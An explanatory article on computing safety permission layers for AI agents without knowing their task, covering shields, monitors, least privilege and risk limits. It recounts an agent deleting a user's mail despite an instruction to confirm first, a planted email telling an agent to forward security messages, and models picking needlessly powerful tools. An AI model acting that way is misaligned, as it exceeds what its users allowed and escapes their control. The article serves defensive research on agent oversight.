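# Can an AI agent's safety permissions be computed without knowing its task?

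## Permissions, tasks and what independence means

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task by choosing actions, whereas a chatbot only answers in text. Most current agents consist of a language model that calls software tools in a loop. The model reads the user's request, calls a tool such as a file search or an email client, reads the result, and picks the next call. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives an ordinary example, in which a user asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a file. That single request leads to searches, retrievals and a write to disk.

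A permission layer is a mechanism outside the model that determines which of the agent's proposed actions may take effect. People who deploy agents want to build one once, check it carefully, and leave it in place while the agent moves from task to task and its developer retrains the model. Whether this is possible depends a good deal on what "independent of the task" means.

### An office assistant

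The example here is an assistant that can read files, send email and delete email. It is a simplified version of an agent that Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, built on a Linux machine to study permission rules. Three tools are enough for this example, but agents in use have many more. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark for office agents that must follow long written instructions, supplies the same 82 tools for every task, 29 of them for email.

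The words "outside the model" matter because an instruction given to the model as text can be lost. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting on her inbox, but it began deleting her mail anyway. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer, as Ahmed (2026) recounts in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records Yue's explanation that the agent lost the instruction during context compaction, when software shortens a long working record to fit the model's input.

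Attacks are another reason to check permissions outside the model. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which analyzes agents as operating systems, points out that a rule in the prompt reaches the model in the same input as the untrusted material it should control, so that material can override the rule. It also warns that an outside check must cover every path from the agent to its effects. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) called this requirement complete mediation in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, and pictured a wall around each protected object, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, put the check at the tool call, where a model's plan becomes an outside effect.

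### States, actions, rewards and policies

The terms *state* and *action* come from reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and reward. The state is the situation at a given moment, including which files exist and what the mailbox holds. An action is something the agent can do, such as sending a particular message to a particular address. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, distinguishes text, which does not change the environment, from structured actions, which query a tool or change the environment. Permission layers apply to the structured actions.

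The *reward* is a number that scores what the agent does. In the survey's formula, the agent earns one amount for completing the task, other amounts for steps of progress, and otherwise nothing. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), the policy takes an observation and a goal stated in ordinary words, and the agent receives the reward at the end if it has met the goal. So the task enters through the reward in training and through the stated goal in use.

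A permission layer is a different function:

L(s, a, h) = allow or refuse

Here s is the current state, a is the proposed action, and h is the history of the run so far. Neither the goal nor the reward appears. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) defines its monitor in nearly this form, as a deterministic function of the proposed event and the trace of past events. A variant in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) computes the state a tool call would produce and blocks the call if that state would violate the rule.

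Some rules depend on what the agent has already done. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, gives the example of a rule against sending anything after a file read. The layer needs only two states to enforce it. It starts in "nothing read", where it allows sends, and the first file read moves it permanently to "file read", where it refuses them. Under this rule, the office assistant can send a lunch invitation at nine, but once it reads the payroll file at ten, it can't send anything for the rest of the run, not even the same invitation.

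### Three meanings of "independent"

Someone who calls a permission layer independent of the task may be making any of these claims:

- Inputs: nobody supplied the task when computing L.
- Guarantee: the promised property holds whatever the task is.
- Cost: the limits take nothing away from any task. If V(g) is the best result an agent could reach on task g without the layer, and V_L(g) the best it could reach with it, then V_L(g) = V(g) for every g.

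The claim about inputs does not imply either of the others. Suppose an administrator, without considering any task, writes a rule for the office assistant that allows every read and every send and refuses every deletion. The rule guarantees that the assistant deletes no email, whatever the task. It does not guarantee that confidential files stay inside the company. They might stay inside for months while users only ask for summaries, because those tasks give the assistant no reason to send anything. But the rule always allowed the assistant to send them out, and it could do so on the first task that involves correspondence. The rule also prevents the assistant from helping a user who wants old newsletters deleted.

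Tsai and Bagdasarian tested almost exactly this rule. They gave their agent 20 tasks with files and email and averaged the results over five trials. With no restrictions, the agent completed 14.0 tasks. It completed 12.2 under a fixed rule that allowed everything except deletion, and none under a fixed rule that refused every action that changes anything, because every task required some writing. The researchers also planted an email that told its reader to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. Of the two rules, only the strict one stopped inappropriate forwarding. Results from 20 hand-made tasks are weak evidence of how often such things happen in real offices, but they show that a rule can be computed without knowing the task and still either allow harm or make the agent useless.

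"Independence" can describe a permission layer's inputs or its guarantee. Work on shields, which are permission layers computed from a model of the environment and a safety rule, distinguishes these two claims. The overview *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* makes the claim about inputs, stating that the specification of safe behaviour is "independent of the agent's learning objective". *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) likewise defines a shield as a function of the history and the agent's choice, whatever policy made that choice. *Alignment Contracts* proves its guarantee for every sequence of actions an agent might propose, without assuming anything about how the language model behaves. The proof does assume that the monitor intercepts every effect and reads each one correctly.

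The evidence is weaker for the claim about how a safety layer affects task performance. The overview on shields describes a simulated drone that delivers packages among buildings in gusty wind. A shield that tolerated no risk of a crash made the drone take a longer route and lowered its final reward. Shields that tolerated a 3% or 5% risk led to a higher reward than training with no shield, so a layer can also help the agent learn. Shield designers do promise minimal intervention. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) defines this precisely using the "maximally permissive" safety controller, which contains every other safe controller. But minimal intervention means intervening no more than the safety rule requires, so even the most permissive safe layer blocks a task if the only route to its goal runs through a forbidden state.

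### Too much and too little

A layer can fail by permitting harm or by forbidding useful work. The shielding literature has a formal term for avoiding each fault. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) defines a shield as "sound" if the agent's behaviour under it is always safe, and "minimally interfering" if it intervenes only where safety requires. For permissions, the corresponding faults are the over-grant, a permission the task does not need, and the under-grant, a missing permission that it does need. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, weighs them unequally because an over-grant widens what a compromised agent could use, while an under-grant spoils the task but gives an attacker no additional access.

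People also tend to notice under-grants sooner than over-grants. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that a mistake in a mechanism that grants explicit permissions tends to refuse access, which people quickly notice, whereas a mistake in a mechanism that lists exclusions tends to allow access, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Testing a layer on everyday work will therefore reveal the under-grants but miss most of the over-grants.

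Refusing more is not always safer. For example, an assistant that cannot delete email cannot remove a password that someone mailed to the whole office. Refusals also often end in a request for the user's approval. Tsai and Bagdasarian point to earlier research in which such requests wore users out until they approved too much, so an under-grant led to an over-grant.

### Safety properties and least privilege

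There are two standards by which to judge a layer, and they treat the task differently.

A *safety property* is a rule that something bad never happens, so any breach occurs at a definite moment. Schneider takes the idea from the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. Formally, if a run breaks the rule, there is some step i after which no continuation of the run could satisfy it. For example, "The assistant never sends email after reading a file" is a safety property, which is breached when the email is sent. "Every client eventually gets an answer" is not a safety property, because the answer may always still come. It would become one if the rule required an answer within one day.

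Schneider proved that a monitor that can only watch a run and stop it can enforce only safety properties. He also noted that it cannot enforce all of them. The one-day deadline suggests why, since a layer that can only refuse actions cannot write the missing reply. *Kairos* (2026) restates the limit for AI agents and adds that a monitor that can hold an action and release it later can enforce strictly more.

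This definition doesn't refer to the agent's task, but the definition of *least privilege* does. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle is that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error, and they added that it leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse.

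For ordinary software this caused little trouble. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a phone app generally serves one purpose, so its developer can settle the permissions before anyone installs it. An agent has no such fixed purpose. Their example is a request to comment on a numbered issue on GitLab, a site for software projects. The agent needs permission only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs permission to write.

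Let P(g) be the permissions that task g needs, and let F be a fixed set granted for all tasks. F avoids every under-grant only if it contains every P(g), and avoids every over-grant only if every P(g) contains it. Both can hold only when all tasks need the same permissions. The office assistant needs only read permission to summarise a report and only send permission to send a lunch invitation, so any fixed set is wrong for at least one of these tasks. Noyan finds that many companies settle for the largest set and, at deployment, give an agent every credential its role might ever need. They made the same compromise for human employees because setting permissions task by task wasn't feasible.

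### What can change after someone builds the layer

Four things can change: the objective, the model's weights, the available actions and the environment.

A new objective or new weights can affect the layer only through the actions the agent proposes. A guarantee that covers every possible proposal therefore survives both changes, as long as the rule still describes the harm people care about. The agent's behaviour within the permitted set is far less stable. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models in 544 simulated scenarios, each with three modest tools and three more powerful ones, any of which could do the job. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, used a needlessly powerful tool in 64.9% of scenarios, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Simulated connection errors made such choices more common. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool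 straight away in only 5 scenarios, but did so in 35 after trying two of the modest ones. Because the study compares different models and not one model before and after training, it cannot show what retraining does. It does show that how much excess permission matters depends on the model.

New actions and a new environment change what the layer was computed from. Surapani and colleagues describe agents that find and combine tools as they work, and cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for one common connection standard. If someone gives the office assistant a "forward" tool, a rule that refuses only "send" doesn't block it, while a rule that refuses everything unlisted blocks it until someone adds it to the list.

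The environment can change even when the tools don't. Yue had tried OpenClaw on a small practice inbox before using it on her real one, which was too large for the instructions that had worked in the trial. A proper permission layer would not have lost its rule that way, but its rule can still go out of date. An administrator might allow deletions because deleted mail stays in a recoverable folder for a month, and then the company might move to a server that erases it at once. The overview on shields acknowledges the general point that a shield gives no protection against reaching a state if the model of the environment wrongly marks that state as harmless.

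### What each layer takes as input

There are five main kinds of layer besides shields. An *allowlist* is a fixed list of the only tools, commands or network destinations an agent may use. A *role ceiling* is the largest set of permissions that anyone in a given job may hold. A *capability* is an unforgeable token that grants the right to use a named resource in stated ways. A *sandbox* is an isolated environment that limits the files, processes and networks a program can reach. *Task-derived permissions* are rules that software generates for each request. Tsai and Bagdasarian's generator bases them on the request, the tool documentation and any context the developer has chosen to trust.

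| Layer | Inputs when built | Inputs at each action | Is the task an input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | Model of the environment, safety property | State, proposed action | No |
| Allowlist | Approved tools, commands or destinations | Name of the tool, command or destination | No |
| Role ceiling | Permissions that each job may need | Role, requested permission | No |
| Capabilities | Resources and the rights to hand out | Token, requested operation | Only if someone issues tokens task by task |
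| Sandbox | Files, processes and networks to expose | Attempted access | No |
| Task-derived permissions | Task, trusted context, tool documentation | Tool call and its arguments | Yes |

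## Shields computed from a model and a safety rule

Shields have the most exact theory of these permission layers. An algorithm uses the model and the safety property to compute which actions the agent may take in each state. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* places the idea within supervisory control theory, a branch of engineering in which a high-level controller disables some actions of the controllers below it. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, applied shields to agents that learn by trial and reward. They wanted to guarantee safety and also have the agent perform well on a criterion not known in advance, which is close to what people want from a general-purpose agent.

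### Working backwards from a breach

The algorithm treats the environment as the agent's opponent in a game. After each action, it assumes the possible outcome that is worst for safety, however unlikely. Gusts of wind and the movements of other vehicles count as the opponent's moves. The designer marks the unsafe states, in which the safety rule has already been broken. The algorithm then looks for dangerous states, from which the opponent can force the agent into an unsafe state whatever the agent does.

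Let Next(s, a) be the set of states to which action a may lead from state s, and let U be the set of unsafe states. The calculation repeats one step:

D₀ = U

Dₖ₊₁ = Dₖ, plus every state s where, for each action a, Next(s, a) contains a member of Dₖ

The algorithm adds a state to the set only if every action available there is bad, because a single good action lets the agent escape. It stops when a round adds no states. Every earlier round adds at least one, so the algorithm always terminates on a finite model. The total work grows only in proportion to the size of the model.

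The remaining states form the safe region, W. In each of these states, the shield permits an action if all its possible outcomes lie in W, and blocks it otherwise. Every state in W has at least one permitted action, because the algorithm marks a state as dangerous if every action there could lead to a dangerous state.

The backward search matters because a breach can become unavoidable long before it happens. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake well before the edge. Another of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Once its valve opens, it must stay open for at least three seconds, and in that time up to six litres could flow in with none flowing out. The shield therefore blocks the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, even though the tank is not yet overfull. An office assistant would face the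 same problem if it could set up an automatic forwarding rule but not remove one. The shield would have to block the rule from being created, even if confidential mail might not leave the company until a week later.

When a safety property depends on the past, such as the rule against sending email after reading a file, the designer adds the relevant history to the state. For the tank's three-second rule, the designer adds a small counter. Combining the tank's rules with the model of its water level produces a game with 602 states.

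### A worked example

Take an environment with four ordinary states and a breach.

| State | Action | Possible outcomes | Shield's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | stay | s0 | Permit |
| s0 | go | s1 | Permit |
| s1 | back | s0 | Permit |
| s1 | go | s2 or s3, as the environment chooses | Block |
| s2 | back | s1 | Permit |
| s2 | go | breach | Block |
| s3 | any | may include a breach | No safe action |

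The dangerous set starts with only the breach. In the first round, the algorithm adds s3, because every action there may lead to a breach. It does not add s2, because the agent can still go back to s1. In the second round, the algorithm looks for states where every action may lead to s3 or to a breach. "Go" in s1 may lead to s3, but "back" leads safely to s0, so the algorithm does not add s1. This round adds no states, so the algorithm stops with the safe region {s0, s1, s2}.

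The shield blocks "go" in s1 because the environment might then move the agent to s3. If the agent starts in s0 and its task rewards reaching s2, the shield makes the task impossible, because the agent can reach s2 only by taking the blocked action. It can safely move between s0 and s1 forever, but it will never earn the reward. This happens even though s2 is in the safe region and an agent that started there could leave. If the task rewarded reaching s1 instead, the same shield would not reduce the reward the agent could earn.

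If the environment picked s3 only once in a million attempts, this shield would still block the action. Designers can instead build shields that allow a stated level of risk, but these give a weaker guarantee.

### An action that the model lacked

Suppose the agent's developers later add an action called "jump", which leads directly from s0 to s3. The safety proof is still correct for the original environment, but it doesn't cover "jump", and the shield has no entry for it. If the software blocks unlisted actions, the guarantee still holds and the agent just can't use "jump". But if the software allows them, the agent can jump to s3 on its first move, and every action from there risks a breach.

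Recomputing the shield is easy here. State s0 still has "stay", so the safe region remains {s0, s1, s2}, and the new shield blocks "jump". But someone has to notice the new action and recompute the shield.

Refusing unlisted actions doesn't help if a listed action has an outcome that the model omits. If "stay" could occasionally lead to s3, the shield would still permit it. Alshiekh and colleagues make this limit explicit. When the environment does something that the model rules out, the game moves to a "paradise state", and the shield permits everything from then on. They count this state as a win for the agent because they require the shield to work only in environments that fit the model.

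### One permission set for every reward

The calculation uses only the states, the actions, their possible outcomes and the unsafe set, and changing the agent's reward changes none of them. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) leaves rewards out of its model for this reason. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists a drone's destination and the temperature among the features a designer can delete to make the model smaller.

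So computing a shield doesn't require knowing the task. Different tasks don't need different shields either, because for safety properties, mixing safe ways of working is also safe. If a drone has one safe way to deliver parcels and another to survey roofs, it won't crash by mixing the two.

A safe strategy is a rule for permitting actions, together with a set of states V that contains no unsafe state. The rule permits at least one action in every state of V, and it permits only actions whose outcomes all stay in V. Two safe strategies, with sets V₁ and V₂, can be combined by allowing in each state any action that either of them permits there. After any allowed step, the run is in V₁ or V₂, so it has not reached an unsafe state and at least one of the strategies permits a next action. The same holds after every later step, so the agent can switch between the strategies any number of times.

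So the union of two safe strategies is safe, and so is the union of all safe strategies. That union is the largest safe permission set, and the backward search produces exactly this set. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) calls it the most permissive safety strategy.

The argument requires the state to contain everything the rule refers to. In the office assistant example, one safe strategy is to read files and never send email, and another is to send email and never read files. If the state records whether the assistant has read anything, the union of these strategies allows both actions at the start and only non-sending actions after the first read, which is the original rule. If the state doesn't record this, the union seems to allow reading and then sending, which breaks the rule.

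The reward can therefore select a policy from the permitted ones but doesn't affect which policies the shield permits. Any policy that chooses only permitted actions is safe. Conversely, a policy that is safe against every response from the environment never takes a blocked action, because a blocked action lets the environment force a breach. The best safe policy for every reward g is therefore still available under the shield. V(g) and V_L(g) are the best results without and with the layer, and the difference between them is exactly what the agent could have gained by being unsafe. For the task that rewards s2, this difference is the whole reward.

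Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, proved a version for agents that see only part of the state. Their shield keeps a list of every state the agent might be in, and permits an action only if it is safe from all of them. The designer needs to know which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities or the rewards. For rules that only forbid certain states, the model may include transitions that never happen, which can make the shield stricter than necessary but not unsafe.

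The union argument fails for goals that the agent must eventually reach. A drone can reach its destination by going left or right around a building, but if it keeps switching between the two, it may never arrive. A shield can stop the drone from draining its battery so far that it can't arrive, but this doesn't guarantee that it will. To guarantee arrival, Carr and colleagues also assume that the agent keeps trying every permitted action in any state it visits infinitely often. The union argument can also fail when some risk is tolerated, because risks that are acceptable individually may add up to an unacceptable one.

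The task can also enter through the safety rule. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives "The UAV must reach the target within 30 minutes" as an example of a safety property (a UAV is an unmanned aircraft). Rules with a deadline are formally safety properties, but a shield built from this one is useless for a task with a different target. Alshiekh and colleagues used a similar rule for *Seaquest*, an Atari game in which a submarine collects divers. The rule forbids the submarine to surface without any divers while it still has enough oxygen. This protects the score more than the submarine, and it would hinder a player with a different goal. The algorithm ignores rewards, but the shield is independent of the task only if the person who writes the rule leaves them out too.

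### Blocking before or after the agent chooses

A shield can remove unsafe actions from the agent's list before the agent chooses, or it can let the agent choose and then replace an unsafe choice. After an office assistant reads a file, for example, a shield could hide the "send" tool or reject the call when the assistant makes it.

If the shield removes unsafe actions in advance, the agent still makes the final choice, but its learning algorithm has to accept a list of forbidden actions, as versions of several common algorithms do. If the shield instead replaces unsafe actions after the agent chooses, it works with any agent, including one that has finished training or has no information about the shield, but the designer must decide what to substitute. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the agent submit a ranked list, from which the shield takes the first safe action. In one of their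 tests, a robot that ranked three actions, with no penalty for the unsafe ones, found the best path, while robots that submitted a single action found a worse one.

Replacing an action also makes it unclear which action should get credit for the result. If an agent in training proposes a crash and the shield brakes instead, the agent receives the reward for braking and may learn to propose crashes. Alshiekh and colleagues consider penalizing the unsafe proposal instead, but point out that even this does not guarantee that the agent will stop making such proposals. They conclude that the shield must stay on after training in both cases.

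A shield gives the same safety guarantee whether it is installed before or after training, but performance depends on the timing. Brorholt and colleagues trained agents to make a car follow another as closely as possible without crashing. Agents trained under the shield had a penalty score of 6,912 (lower is better). Agents that got the shield only after training scored 11,371, because it kept interrupting the way they had learned to drive. Choosing the shield's replacement actions more cleverly lowered this only to 10,768. A fixed shield can therefore keep a newly trained policy safe but work badly with it until the policy has trained under the shield.

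### When no safe action is left

Inside the safe region, the shield can always permit at least one action. It may have none to permit if the agent starts outside the region or if an event missing from the model moves the agent there. If the starting state is dangerous, no shield can give an absolute guarantee of safety, so the designer has to relax the requirement or change the environment.

The designer prepares a fallback in case the agent leaves the region during a run. The fallback may be a fixed action, such as braking or landing, or whichever action carries the least risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes software that uses the second kind, permitting the least unsafe actions when none meets the risk limit. Comparing actions this way requires probabilities. A pure worst-case model of the example above could not rank the actions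 in s3, since each may lead to a breach.

Software agents can often fall back on refusing every tool call, which is harmless because it usually leaves things as they are. This fallback works like "stay" in s0. A drone in flight has no equivalent. Refusing does not help when the harm is already under way, for example when someone has mailed a password to the whole office.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

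Schneider showed that a monitor limited to watching a run and stopping it can enforce only safety properties. This result follows from three conditions.

- The rule must judge each run by itself, because the monitor sees only one run.
- If a partial run breaks the rule, no continuation may repair it. The program might halt before the repair comes, so the monitor cannot wait for it.
- Any run that breaks the rule must do so after a finite number of steps, since the monitor has to act at some point.

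The second condition excludes rules such as "every deleted file has a backup, even if the agent makes it later", because the agent might delete the file and then stop before making the backup. A monitor can enforce the stricter rule that the backup comes first.

Limits on what someone can infer from an agent's behaviour fail the first condition. For example, an assistant might answer questions about redundancies with "no comment" when the company plans some, and with "none are planned" otherwise. Neither reply contains a confidential file, but a colleague who knows the pattern learns the secret from "no comment". To detect the leak, a monitor would have to compare this run with one in which the secret was different. Schneider notes that monitors presented as a defence against such leaks actually enforce a stricter rule that happens to prevent them. The ban on sending after reading is a rule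 of this kind.

Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, distinguished the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, and used this distinction to work out which safety properties it can enforce. Roughly, a rule is enforceable if every breach results from an action the monitor could have refused. For example, a monitor can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure" because it can refuse the login. It cannot enforce "deliver within three time units of a request" because the breach happens when time runs out, and the monitor cannot keep time from passing.

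A shield has an advantage here because it has a model of what may happen next. Schneider explicitly excluded mechanisms with such knowledge from his analysis. In *Seaquest*, the submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield meets this deadline by narrowing the allowed moves to surfacing while there is still time. This works because the submarine must make a move at every step and the shield controls all of its moves.

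Schneider also showed that monitors running together enforce all their rules, so an organisation can add one without rechecking the others. Shields can't always be combined this way, because a shield must leave the agent something to do, whereas a monitor can always halt the program. If one shield forbids a drone to turn left and another forbids everything else, the drone has no permitted action. The designer has to solve the game again for both rules together.

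### What the experiments tested

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in small simulated worlds. In a 9-by-9 grid, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a set order without hitting a wall or standing on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. In a 15-by-9 grid, it had to avoid a moving opponent. A desktop computer built the first shield in 2 seconds and the second in 0.6 seconds. Only the robots without a shield collected penalties for breaches. A simulated car also learned to drive around a block. It never crashed with a shield, but was still crashing at the end of training without one. In *Seaquest*, the shield prevented every breach and left the agent's performance unchanged.

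These results confirm that the software works as proved, and that the protection need not slow learning down. They don't test a change of task, because each world had one reward. Könighofer and colleagues came closest to testing this, using a two-player version of the computer game *Snake*. A player wins if their snake eats all the apples of its own colour, or if the other snake crashes into it.

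The researchers trained two agents with different rewards. The cautious one earned 30 points per apple and 100 for winning by eating apples, and it learned to keep away from the other snake. The reckless one earned 10 points per apple and 100 for any win, which encouraged it to cut off the other snake at close range. The researchers used the same method to compute both agents' shields from the positions of the snakes and a rule against collisions. Both agents collected more reward in training with a shield than without one. The two agents played on different maps, so the comparison is imperfect.

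The researchers then tested four versions of the reckless agent, each trained differently. Each version played 1,000 games with a strict shield and 1,000 without a shield. In the table, "penalty" means that the agent lost 100 points during training for each action the shield blocked.

| Training of the reckless agent | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
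| Strict shield, no penalty | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, penalty | 776 | 919 |
| Loose shield, penalty | 741 | 925 |

The four agents had different weights and habits, as the middle column shows, but with the shield on they won almost equally often, and none lost a game through a collision. This is good evidence, on a small scale, that a shield can keep working when the agent's policy changes.

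Könighofer and colleagues computed these shields during the run rather than once in advance. While the snake moves along a corridor, their software examines the next crossing and rates the possible turns by looking a limited number of steps ahead. Looking up to 17 steps ahead took less than a second. For a comparable game, earlier researchers had needed about six hours to compute a shield in advance that looked 10 steps ahead. So a shield can be independent of the task and still require new computation throughout the run.

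Pranger and Könighofer returned to shields computed in advance. They extended MiniGrid, a popular set of grid worlds for reinforcement learning, with slippery floors and moving opponents, and wrote software that automatically translates each world into a model. In one world, the agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava, with a 10% chance of slipping. It gains 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 1 for falling into the lava. Over five runs for each setting, agents with a shield earned high rewards early and had few accidents. Some accidents still happened because the shields allowed a small risk. The agent without a shield eventually earned a reasonable reward, but it fell into the lava throughout training.

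In the other world, an opponent patrols the grid, and the shield tolerated no risk. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid the opponent and its reward stayed low. Here the shield made the task easier because the agent didn't have to learn by trial and error how to avoid getting caught.

Shields can also sometimes make an agent worse at its task. Carr and colleagues simulated a rover that must cross a grid without running out of fuel. Their shield sends the rover back to recharge whenever it might otherwise be stranded. When they cut the time limit to under 13 steps, the unshielded rover often reached the goal by risking running out of fuel, but the shielded rover did not reach it. The difference faded with longer limits.

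All these worlds have far fewer states than an office. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that the best methods handle billions of states, but the MiniGrid software lists every state, which Pranger and Könighofer acknowledge restricts it to small models. An assistant that writes free text has far more possible actions than a snake at a crossing. A shield for such an assistant needs a coarse model, such as one that records only whether the assistant has read a file.

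### Removing the shield after training

The *Snake* results suggest that practising only safe behaviour doesn't prepare an agent to go on without the shield. Without a shield, the reckless agent that had never had one won 870 games, while those that had trained under one won between 698 and 776 and collided more often. The shield had kept them out of trouble so reliably that they never experienced the consequences of a bad turn. Adding a penalty for each blocked action didn't make up for this. Könighofer and colleagues suspect that the penalty came too early, at a turn that might lead to a collision several moves later, so the agent had difficulty connecting the two.

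Carr and colleagues were more hopeful, writing that their agents "remain safe" after the shield is gone. They trained agents for 5,000 episodes in each of six small worlds and counted the episodes in which an agent breached the safety rule. On average, agents that never had a shield breached it in 3,153 episodes during learning and 1,023 afterwards. Agents that kept the shield never breached it. Agents that lost the shield abruptly after 1,000 episodes breached it in 1,867 episodes during learning and 502 afterwards. For the last group, the researchers gradually lowered the probability of applying the shield from 1 to 0, and these agents breached the rule in 27 episodes during learning and 5 afterwards.

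Differences in how the researchers removed the shield probably explain much of the disagreement. Carr's agents kept learning as the shield was phased out. An agent that took an action the shield would have blocked could experience the consequences and adjust, while the shield still caught most of its other mistakes. Könighofer and colleagues switched the shield off and tested the policies without further training.

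Agents without a shield also fared differently in the two settings. In *Snake*, such an agent could learn to play well from its own collisions. Carr's agents saw only part of the state and seldom earned a reward, so those without a shield often learned very little. Even after abruptly losing their shield, Carr's agents had half as many breaches as agents that had never had one, the reverse of what happened in *Snake*.

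Gradually removing the shield therefore looks like a good way to teach caution, but the agent loses the shield's guarantee. Carr and colleagues recommend it mainly for shields that are stricter than necessary, where entering a forbidden state is unfortunate but not dangerous. Five breaches may be acceptable for a rover in a simulated grid, but even one would be too many for an assistant with access to the payroll file. The agent also learned its remaining caution as part of a policy for one particular reward, whereas the shield was computed without a reward.

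## Risk limits and errors in the shield's model

If a strong gust could blow a drone into a building wherever it flies, a shield that allows no risk would have to keep it on the ground. Once designers accept a small risk, one permission set may no longer suit every reward. Errors in the shield's model can also make it permit unsafe actions, and some rewards lead the agent to those actions.

### Limiting the risk of each action

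A *probabilistic shield* uses a model that gives the probability of each outcome. It permits an action if the lowest achievable chance of a breach within the next h steps, starting with that action, is at most a limit ε.

Let P(s′ | s, a) be the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. Let r(s, h) be the lowest chance of a breach within h steps that any policy could achieve from s. It is 1 if s is unsafe, and r(s, 0) is 0 for every other state. The remaining values follow from two equations:

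R(s, a, h) = the sum over all s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × r(s′, h − 1)

r(s, h) = the smallest R(s, a, h) among the actions available in s

The shield permits action a in state s if R(s, a, h) ≤ ε. The number of steps, h, has to be finite because even a tiny chance of a breach at each step becomes a near-certainty over unlimited time. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests setting h to the mission length or the expected battery life.

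As in the safety game, the reward does not appear in these equations. Leaving it out also saves a great deal of computation. The safety models in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) were at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full models.

However, the equations assume that the agent will act as safely as it can after the current action, which an agent pursuing a reward may not do.

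### Small risks that add up

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the problem with a 10% risk limit over four steps. Suppose that any failure is a breach, and that at each step the agent chooses between action A, which never fails, and action B, which fails 8% of the time.

At step one, the shield calculates that the lowest achievable risk after choosing B is 8%, because the agent could then choose A three times. This is below the limit, so the shield permits B. If the agent survives, the shield repeats the calculation at step two and gets the same answer, and it goes on to permit B at every step.

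An agent never takes a risk if A earns it more reward, but if B earns more, it chooses B every time, and its chance of a breach over four steps is 1 − 0.92⁴, or 28.4%. That is almost three times the limit, although every action passed the test. If the run lasts 20 steps and the shield still looks four steps ahead, the chance rises to 81%.

So whatever the agent's reward, the shield guarantees that the agent could keep its future risk below 10%, but not that it will do so.

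### Three ways to treat the risky action

| Rule for action B | Most times the agent can use B | Highest chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Permit it whenever the agent could be safe afterwards | 4 | 28.4% |
| Permit it only if the agent has not used it before | 1 | 8% |
| Forbid it | 0 | 0% |

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* favors permitting B each time, arguing that a rule with a memory blocks actions because of earlier risks, even when the agent came through them unharmed. This is partly right, because an agent that has survived B is in the same position as one that chose A, and using B now adds the same 8% to its future risk. But a company that runs 1,000 such agents would expect about 284 breaches if they always chose B, and 80 if each chose it once. Someone who sets a 10% limit for a run probably means the risk of the whole run.

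Forbidding B is simple and keeps the total low, but in other environments the same approach can leave the agent with no permitted action even though a safe policy exists. Jansen and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with the safest one available. Their shield permits an action if δ times its risk is no greater than the risk of the safest action, where δ is a number between 0 and 1, so the safest action is always permitted. In the four-step example, A has no risk, so the shield forbids B for any δ above zero. But this relative limit doesn't cap the total. If the safest action in some state had a 40% risk and δ were 0.5, the shield would permit an action with an 80% risk.

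Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, cap the total risk by giving each step its own limit, with these limits summing to no more than the overall one. They prove that this keeps the whole run within the overall limit if the starting state is safe enough and the shield estimates the risks correctly. Dividing 10% equally over four steps gives 2.5% each, which rules out B. A designer could instead assign 9% to the first step and a third of a percent to each later step, which permits B only at the start, but must choose this split before the run.

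A risk budget lets the agent choose when to take risks. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) adds a "violation budget" to the state, which is the probability of a breach that the agent is still allowed. When the agent acts, it also assigns a new budget to each possible outcome. The average of these new budgets, weighted by the probability of each outcome, must not exceed the old budget, and any outcome that is a breach counts as a budget of 100%.

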